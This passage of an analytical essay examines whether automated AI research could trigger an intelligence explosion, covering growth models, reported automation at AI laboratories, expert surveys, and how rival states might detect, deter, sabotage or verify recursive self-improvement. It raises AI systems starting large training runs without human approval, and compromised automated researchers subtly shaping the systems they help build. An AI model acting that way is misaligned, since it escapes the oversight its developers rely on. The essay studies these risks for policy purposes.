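S = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In the formula S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), S is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace computing power, and a negative ρ means that each is of limited use without the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case ρ = −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. This is because L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so if K stays at 1, S approaches (½)^(−5), or 32.

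The limit is very sensitive to ρ. If ρ is −1, unlimited researchers can only double the speed of progress, so an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is impossible. If ρ is −0.2, multiplying the workforce by 5,000, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, speeds up progress about 14-fold. Scarce computing power could therefore rule out their tenfold speed-up or still allow it, depending on the value of ρ, which nobody knows well.

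In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how readily research labour can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted the data in two ways, and according to Tadepalli, the results range from extra labour being useless without extra chips to labour readily replacing them.

The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If a method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, laboratories have to test ideas at close to full scale, and the tests need more computing power as the largest models grow. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for the tests and for the largest models in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if tests have to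 be that large. But developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI researchers became better at such predictions, they could do far more with the same chips.

### Quantity and quality

In the basic model, enough mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same problem applies to copies of a weak AI. In Tadepalli's version of the model, AI therefore has to become more capable and more efficient at the same time. More capable means that it can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, and more efficient means that the same chips can run more automated researchers.

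For AI research to keep speeding up, AI has to both take on more research tasks and become more efficient at them. If it becomes very efficient at writing code but can't choose experiments, the people choosing experiments will hold up the research. If it can do almost every task but runs no more efficiently than before, the same number of automated researchers has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by combining the length of the tasks that AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in a set of software and research tasks. Each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. On this estimate, capability is rising more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency is borderline, with an estimated r of 1.07.

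Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from the range that published evidence supports. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges, and the model ignores shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The runs more strongly support the conclusion that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of them. If Tadepalli is right, the cost of running AI matters at least as much as when it will match the best human researchers, which is the focus of much public discussion.

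In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the number of chips is fixed. They model research in several sectors that help one another, so that better software helps engineers design better chips, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Like the 20-month result above, this indicates rapid acceleration and isn't a literal forecast. It does show that an r somewhat below 1 for software wouldn't be enough to conclude that progress levels off, because feedback through chips and the economy could make up the shortfall. However, that feedback requires new factories, and rivals would have years to see them being built.

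### How speed turns time into distance

The growth model can also show how a lead changes over time. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of chips, and the follower starts its recursion three months after the leader. The follower can't copy anything from the leader, and each country's first doubling takes six months. The table shows the ratio of the leader's AI efficiency to the follower's.

| Months since the leader started | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
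|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The follower is three months behind in every cell. At r = 2 that lag gives the leader a nearly fivefold advantage, while at r = 0.5 the advantage almost disappears. Hendrycks and colleagues' fear of a decisive lead therefore depends on r being above 1, or on something else that speeds up the leader, such as a larger stock of chips.

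A short lead also takes time to become a long one. A three-month lead is worth thirty months of old-pace progress only once the tenfold pace has lasted three months, and in Chan and colleagues' calculation the pace rises gradually. When the leader first reaches the tenfold pace, after 17 months, its three-month lead is worth only about 18 months of old-pace progress. A rival would see a modest gap for more than a year, then see it widen very fast.

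Copying would undo much of this. A follower that stole the leader's software at month 18 would gain more if recursion were faster, nearly fivefold at r = 2 but only 14% at r = 0.5.

### What the laboratories have measured

These models describe fully automated research, which no laboratory has achieved. The 2026 data cover partial automation, and most measure how much work AI does, not how fast AI improves.

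Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. By September the share was above 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter.

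Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Nobody at Anthropic suggests that its models began to improve 45 times as fast.

More code need not mean faster progress, for several reasons. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as tidying up old programs. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude, Anthropic would probably have lived with the errors. People also have to check what AI produces, and code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Choosing among ideas has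 become another, since staff now generate far more of them than they can pursue. Finally, an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them, however quickly an AI writes the code for it.

A more direct measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic listed 378 kinds of work in its model development, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude did 26% of the work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company hasn't published the list of tasks. The effect on speed could be modest. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 35% faster.

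Anthropic also gives each new model the code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 sped it up threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. This shows how quickly AI has improved at running experiments towards a fixed goal. The test code has far more room for improvement than code experts have already refined, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

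Choosing what to do next is harder to automate, and the evidence on it is more mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step and had its models suggest one instead. An AI judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

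Later models may have closed some of that gap. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended research problems, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 made 2.3 times as much progress for the same computing power. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That matters for the chip shortage because an AI that wastes fewer experiments needs fewer chips. But the AI didn't choose the eight problems, so the test doesn't show whether it can choose a problem worth solving.

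METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in mid-2028.

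This measures recursive self-improvement only indirectly. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, and much research has no such answers. Time horizons have also grown partly because companies use more computing power each year. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth. If that share still holds, the horizon would still double quickly without additional chips, about every eight months.

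Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

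A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without help from AI, and automation could be keeping it steady. The speed-up may also have begun after the October measurements. Still, measured progress is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and the record is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide acceleration by the autumn. Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster since the summer may describe Anthropic better than Google.

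### How the experts divide

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed day-and-a-half meeting of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected fast progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

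The participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures:

- AI takes over a growing share of research, and the gain in productivity rises from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- AI takes over a growing share, but each improvement takes so much more work that capabilities level off anyway.
- AI takes over some tasks completely and others not at all, so the remaining tasks set the pace. This resembles Lambert's argument about lossy self-improvement and Jones's about weak links.
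- Progress may be fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central.

In the growth model, the first two pictures correspond to values of r above and below 1. In the third, research would follow the formula for scarce chips, with human labour as the scarce input. The equations don't cover the fourth, because they assume a fixed list of tasks. The fourth would be the most reassuring for anyone worried about loss of control, because people would stay involved even when research moved fast.

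*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, which began a few weeks after the workshop and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

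The participants disagreed more about speed. Sixteen doubted, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Most researchers at the leading companies thought the path to automated research was clear, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles.

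The company researchers have seen models that nobody else has, and one said that the objections from earlier years had turned out to be false. But they work for firms that gain from high expectations, and people who believe in fast progress are more likely to take such jobs. Academics told the interviewers that they face the opposite pressure, because colleagues may regard anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion as a crank.

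The numbers should not be read as a poll of the field, because 157 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited didn't take part. They found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so people who had never thought much about the subject were unlikely to be included. The interviews are also more than a year old. Several participants wanted to see AI complete 40-hour tasks as evidence of progress towards automated research, and METR's latest figure is within one doubling of that.

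People close to the work mostly forecast fast progress. Clark's 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 concerns automation, not acceleration, so it would be compatible with r below 1. OpenAI likewise aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that feedback through software alone would sustain acceleration, compared with about 65% for feedback through chip design and 80% for feedback through chip production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further, announcing an intelligence explosion "in 2027 After All" in the title of its November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

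Chan and colleagues think that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Davidson, Eth and Clark are among the co-authors, so the paper's agreement with the more confident forecasters isn't independent confirmation.

### The measurement that would help most

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will easily settle the dispute, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard in 2025, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that models would soon catch up. Rapid automation is just as ambiguous, since it could be the start of an acceleration, or AI could be finishing the easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones.

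Whether automated AI research is speeding up or levelling off should show in how long each doubling of efficiency takes when computing power is held constant. Successive doublings should take less time if research is accelerating, and more time if it is levelling off, even as the automated workforce grows. The amount of code written or the number of tasks automated can't settle the question, because both should rise in either case.

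Tadepalli's simulations also suggest that the most useful thing to measure is how fast AI is becoming more efficient to run. Knowing this would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion happened in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. But published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

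A company could measure gains in efficiency by choosing a fixed set of research tasks and recording how much computing power each new model needs to complete them to the same standard. It would also need to record how much research effort went into the improvement. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Without those figures, an outsider who saw efficiency rise faster couldn't tell whether AI had started a feedback loop or the company had just bought more chips.

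Historical records will never separate these causes completely, because staff, chips and AI assistance have all grown at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. A laboratory might give several teams the same problem and the same small allocation of chips, but give some teams ten times as many AI researchers as others. If the larger teams progressed hardly any faster, a shortage of chips would probably hold back recursive self-improvement too. If they progressed several times as fast, the argument that recursive self-improvement must level off for lack of chips would be much weaker.

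## Whether rivals could detect it in time and deter it

A company could check whether its research was speeding up by timing its experiments and counting its chips, but a rival government would have to judge from outside. That government would then have to decide whether to threaten the company's home country, and perhaps whether to carry out the threat, before self-improvement had gone too far to stop.

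### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may watch the wrong things. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on chips, computing power and data centres, which spies and satellites can monitor. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much, none of which would show up in a satellite photograph. Senior US policymakers professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having spent far less on it than American companies spent on their leading models.

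A government could therefore see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. It could also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

The DeepSeek case is better evidence about unexpected discoveries than about recursive self-improvement, which needs a great many chips. A government that tracked those chips would know which companies were capable of recursive self-improvement, but not whether any had started.

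Spying could help with that, but Arnold expects it to work better for China than for the United States. China has to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, but their security is poor. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state, although many of them publish their models. A Chinese threat against recursive self-improvement in the United States might therefore rest on better information than an American threat against it in China. Spying also causes tension, because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too.

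Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services hardly need an excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to its importance as American ones. This is a good answer to doubts that governments would look, but a weaker one to the worry that they would misread what they found. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could have excellent information about an American laboratory and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

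Even the US government has no regular figures on its own country's AI companies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no one, from the AI laboratories to the leading hardware vendors, systematically reports how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements come from AI's own ideas. They also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though a company with such a system might have good reasons not to disclose it.

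Anthropic has published some figures of this kind, but it chose what to measure and when to publish. Toner and colleagues call such releases "patchy", partly because companies may prefer to share whatever helps them attract investors. Europe's code of practice for AI companies and California's transparency law do little to fill the gap. The workshop's participants thought AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

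### Signs that a recursion had begun

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. The table combines some of these with signs from the workshop.

| Sign | What it might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A company employs fewer researchers | AI has taken over their work | The company may be short of money. Headcount may also stay high until just before full automation, because AI makes the remaining people more valuable |
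| More of its chips run AI for internal use | AI agents are doing research | Demand from customers may have fallen |
| Chips take a larger share of the research budget | AI is replacing staff | Chip prices may have risen, or the company may be training a bigger model |
| AI may start large training runs without approval | AI is directing the research | Written rules may differ from practice, in either direction |
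| The company keeps its best model to itself for longer | The model is more valuable as a researcher than as a product | Safety tests or regulators may be holding up the release |
| Models need less computing power for the same result | Research is speeding up | People may have made the discovery, or the data may be poor |
| AI scores higher on tests of research skill | AI could do the work | Tests leave out long, vague tasks, and the questions may have leaked into the training data |

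Outsiders can estimate headcount from professional networking sites and spending from public accounts. Most of the other signs are visible only from inside the company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate information about a company's chip use as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how productive the company's research is. A foreign government would have to steal that information or persuade the company's home country to share it.

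Many of these signs also appear only after the work has been automated. A laboratory might automate everything except the choice of research direction and still progress slowly because people were making that choice. If AI then took over this last task, progress could jump while the share of automated work rose by only a few percent, so rivals could find this step one of the hardest to detect, even though it would be the most likely to alarm them.

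Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a recursion. An intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where the rival had, and in 10% of cases where it hadn't. If the alarm sounds, the chance that a recursion is under way is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. About two in three alarms would be false, even though the service is right 90% of the time overall.

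A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 81%. But independent signs are hard to find. A company losing customers might both dismiss researchers and move idle chips to internal work, and an analyst could easily mistake these for two independent signs.

### How long a rival would have to react

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that rivals would have time to respond at all. He points out that a threat against fully automated research draws the line at the last possible moment. A state could be using AI for ordinary software development one day and for recursive self-improvement the next. A rival might not even have identified the self-improvement before it produced a decisive weapon, if that took only days or weeks.

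Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. The growth models mostly support this. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, for example, progress took about 17 months to become ten times as fast.

A rival couldn't use all of those 17 months. Suppose the first clear signs reach its intelligence service five months late, its leaders take four months to agree that the danger is real, and sabotage takes three months to organise. That leaves five months. A state could prepare its sabotage in advance, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but it would be harder to shorten the time its leaders take to agree. The final months may also be useless if the leading state can by then protect itself against any attack.

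Slow recursive self-improvement gives a rival time to respond, but it may never produce a decisive lead, in which case the rival has less reason to attack. If the process is very fast, it produces that lead before the rival can respond. Delaney thinks deterrence is most likely to work when the process takes months to years. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, though Delaney thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

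Abecassis prefers earlier limits, on advanced chip factories or on large concentrations of computing power. Such limits are easier to monitor and give a rival more warning, but they would delay many harmless uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier limits, and they argue that inspections designed to detect a recursion could later help enforce stricter rules.

### Advancing in small steps

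A state could also try to avoid provoking its rivals by moving slowly, in steps that are each too small to be worth a fight but eventually add up to a large gain. Strategists call this salami slicing. Delaney suggests the United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever giving China a clear moment to intervene.

Recursive self-improvement can advance gradually, which makes it hard for a rival to decide when to act. Even if Beijing had watched the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rise from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, it would have had trouble saying in which month the share became intolerable. Abecassis expects the help that AI gives researchers to keep increasing smoothly.

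Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO hasn't announced exactly when it would shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

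In both examples, everyone can see the provocation when it happens, because a power cut is obvious and radar tracks a jet. A laboratory that lets its AI approve one more kind of experiment gives no such visible sign. An ambiguous threat may therefore deter recursive self-improvement that is openly announced, or huge and sudden, but it will have much less effect on a gradual shift inside a company that believes nobody is watching.

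The threatening state can also escalate gradually, starting with a protest or a minor act of sabotage. The other side learns from these responses where the limit lies. Chan and colleagues want governments to clarify beforehand whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. Both measures would leave the two sides with less to discover during a crisis.

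States could also demand inspections instead of relying on guesses. Abecassis finds this argument circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the limit, but it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack if the rival crosses the limit. This is less of a problem if spies can already see a good deal, which they probably can while the laboratories' security is poor. If security improves before inspections are in place, the state might have to threaten something unrelated to AI, and such blackmail would be much more dangerous.

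### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Deterrence by denial means convincing a state that its project will fail, whereas deterrence by punishment means convincing it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which strategists usually consider more stable than punishment, but denial is a weak deterrent unless sabotage is likely to succeed.

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without ending it. Developers who discover a sabotaged training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotage each other's AI, and both keep advancing, but more slowly. The exercises are evidence of how players behave rather than of how well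 sabotage works, and Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small.

Sabotage may not slow recursive self-improvement enough. If the process runs at ten times the ordinary pace, halving its speed still leaves it at five times that pace. To bring it back to normal, the saboteur would have to destroy 90% of the gains every month.

Delaney gives two reasons to expect more from sabotage. Protecting its data centres would take money and time the leader could have spent on research. Sabotage could also damage the leader's confidence in its own models. If China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not dare use it for military planning. Recursion could make this problem worse. Sarma and colleagues warn that automated researchers have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code and data, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly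 influence the systems it helped to build. A laboratory whose AIs had designed several generations of systems would find it hard to prove that no attacker had influenced them.

### The danger of attacking too soon

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND think the threat could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing which development should trigger an attack. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He also doubts the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

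Arnold describes how such a balance might fail. American leaders suspect that Beijing believes the United States is close to superintelligence and will attack for that reason, so they consider attacking first. Chinese leaders can follow the same reasoning, which gives them a motive to move even earlier. This can happen even if neither side is close to superintelligence.

The RAND researchers also argue that a credible threat of sabotage might not deter any state. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or was sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

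Invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and losing the project to sabotage is worth −1. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, carrying on has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − p, or 10 − 11p. Carrying on is therefore better than giving up unless p is above about 91%, a success rate hardly any saboteur could promise.

If the threat instead covers only recursion, a state that obeys can keep its AI-assisted research and commercial services, so obeying might be worth 3. Carrying on is then the better choice only if 10 − 11p is more than 3, so a 64% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the state. The RAND objection is therefore much stronger against a threat to all advanced AI than against a threat to fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja make the related point that such a threat could push a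 determined state towards less risky methods, even if it didn't stop the state's programme.

They also reply more broadly that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence. If rivals are going to consider sabotage anyway, they argue, it is better for them to discuss limits and the escalation ladder in advance.

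This answers part of the RAND case. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead would consider an attack, and it would be more likely to blunder if the two sides had never talked. But an official policy of sabotage adds dangers. Armed forces would prepare for such attacks and keep their plans ready. Leaders who had promised to act would look weak if they waited for better evidence. And if both sides deliberately kept their data centres vulnerable, each would know that the other could strike at any time.

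The reply also compares MAIM with an uncontrolled race, which isn't the only alternative. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each improves its intelligence gathering, keeps up in research and makes its society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In their view, a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less to gain by attacking.

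Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many small steps. If it does, promises and resilience look safer than a standing threat. But if self-improvement suddenly sped up, the same measures would leave rivals facing a well-protected project that they had promised not to interfere with. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends largely on how fast self-improvement is likely to be, and governments may have to choose before anyone knows how fast that is.

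Hendrycks and Khoja cite America's vague nuclear threat against cyberattacks to show that ambiguity deters, but this example raises a further problem for their argument. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review made a threat of this kind, which could deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

### What Delaney's estimate implies

Delaney's estimate of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, combines many of these doubts. The first factor, whether Chinese leaders expect to be disempowered, depends on their intelligence services and their imagination as well as on the military balance. Delaney expects them to pay more attention as AI affects more of the world, but thinks they may find talk of total dominance hard to take seriously.

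The second factor is Chinese action that causes a six-month delay. Fear of retaliation makes this less likely, as does the novelty of attacking what most people regard as civilian businesses. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

The third factor, an American retreat, is plausible because Americans would probably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world through AI. Retreating would be easier if China agreed to slow down as well. But the US government might think China was bluffing, or fear looking weak.

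The same three numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

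The chance of a six-month delay is the sum of the last two rows, 42%. A delay of that length could erase most of America's average seven-month lead even if it refused to back down. The third row describes the most dangerous outcome, because China has attacked and neither side has yielded. By Delaney's numbers, sabotage makes the United States back down in three cases out of five.

Changing one factor makes a moderate difference to the chance that deterrence works. Raising the first from 70% to 90% brings that chance to 32%, and raising either of the others from 60% to 80% brings it to 34%. All three would have to be around 80% for deterrence to have an even chance.

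In practice the factors would probably rise and fall together. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. If a convincing US threat of severe retaliation cut the second and third factors to 40% each, the result would fall to 11%. If China instead offered to halt its own projects under inspection, and both factors rose to 80%, the result would be 45%. Diplomacy could therefore change the odds more than better sabotage would.

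The calculation also complicates deterrence, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. If Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down itself afterwards, it might decide not to race. Delaney adds that it might instead race in secret, which brings back the problem of detection.

### What inspectors could establish

If two states agreed to avoid recursive self-improvement, inspectors would find it easiest to check their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how they could compare a data centre with its building plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and use cameras to check that nobody removed chips. Satellite images and suppliers' records could help reveal undeclared sites. Developers can increasingly spread training across many small sites, which are harder to find, but tracking each chip from the factory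 onwards and protecting whistleblowers would still work.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses ways to distinguish training a model from inference, which means running a finished one. That distinction would be less useful for detecting recursive self-improvement, because automated researchers are finished models and much of their work is inference, just like answering customers' questions. Their experiments could consist of many small training runs, none alarming by itself.

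Inspectors could learn more by having the operator declare what every chip had done, then rerunning a random sample of that work to see whether the results matched. If a state disguised 1% of its computing jobs and inspectors reran 300 jobs chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false declaration. Special hardware might also let them check the code without seeing its secrets. But neither method would reveal a cluster that the state had never declared.

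Even a truthful record of every computation might not show whether a person or an AI was directing the research, because the same experiment uses the same chips whoever thought of it. To find out, inspectors would need access to the research process. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of code and sting operations. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave much fuller records of their work than people do, which would help. Inspectors could read those records, look at which decisions need a person's approval, and interview the people who gave it. They would still have to judge whether those people had directed the research or only approved it, for example if someone had approved 500 experiments in an afternoon.

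Verification could give good evidence of how many automated researchers a site could support, and reasonable evidence of what they were working on. It would give weaker evidence of whether people were still in control, which is what separates AI-assisted research from recursive self-improvement. An agreement that limited the number of chips available for AI research would therefore be easier to check than one that banned full autonomy.

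Any such agreement would also become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which two leading AI powers stop advancing but computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that cheats could reach the next level of capability, even though the gap to that level hasn't changed. If a secret project started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months, and available computing power doubles every year, one started after two years would need only three months, and one started after five years about 11 days. Inspectors who need three months to discover cheating could therefore protect this pause for about two years. To protect a longer one, they would have to detect cheating faster, or the two states would have to limit the growth of computing power.

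### How long the threat would last

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race and think deterrence deserves serious study, but they expect it to delay progress, not halt it permanently. Sabotage works best against large data centres, but researchers elsewhere keep improving algorithms and chips, so the same work needs less and less equipment.

If better software kept cutting the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a recursion that needed 100,000 chips today would need 16,000 after two years and about 1,000 after five, even if the chips didn't improve. A saboteur can watch a few enormous sites but not every building that could hold 1,000 chips. The largest projects would remain vulnerable, which would still limit how far ahead anyone could get, but more and more states and companies would be able to start a recursion.

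Deterrence could also become more dangerous as AI projects become harder to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to improve their security, perhaps with AI's help. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state that still wanted to deter its rival would have only missiles left. It might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether the risk of nuclear war would be higher under deterrence or in an open race.

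MAIM is meant only to give states time to establish reliable inspections, so being temporary doesn't count against it if they use that time well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also value the extra time because researchers could spend it on alignment. They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was imminent, and little else could be done about it. With recursive self-improvement, a government would probably have to act before its evidence was that strong.

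## Whether to name the process or a level of capability

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to tell the rival what would trigger the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter a process, fully autonomous AI research. Senator Sanders's bill would ban a level of capability, superintelligence. The commission that proposed a new Manhattan Project wanted the United States to reach a different level, AGI. If two governments understand one of these terms differently, one can cross the other's red line by accident.

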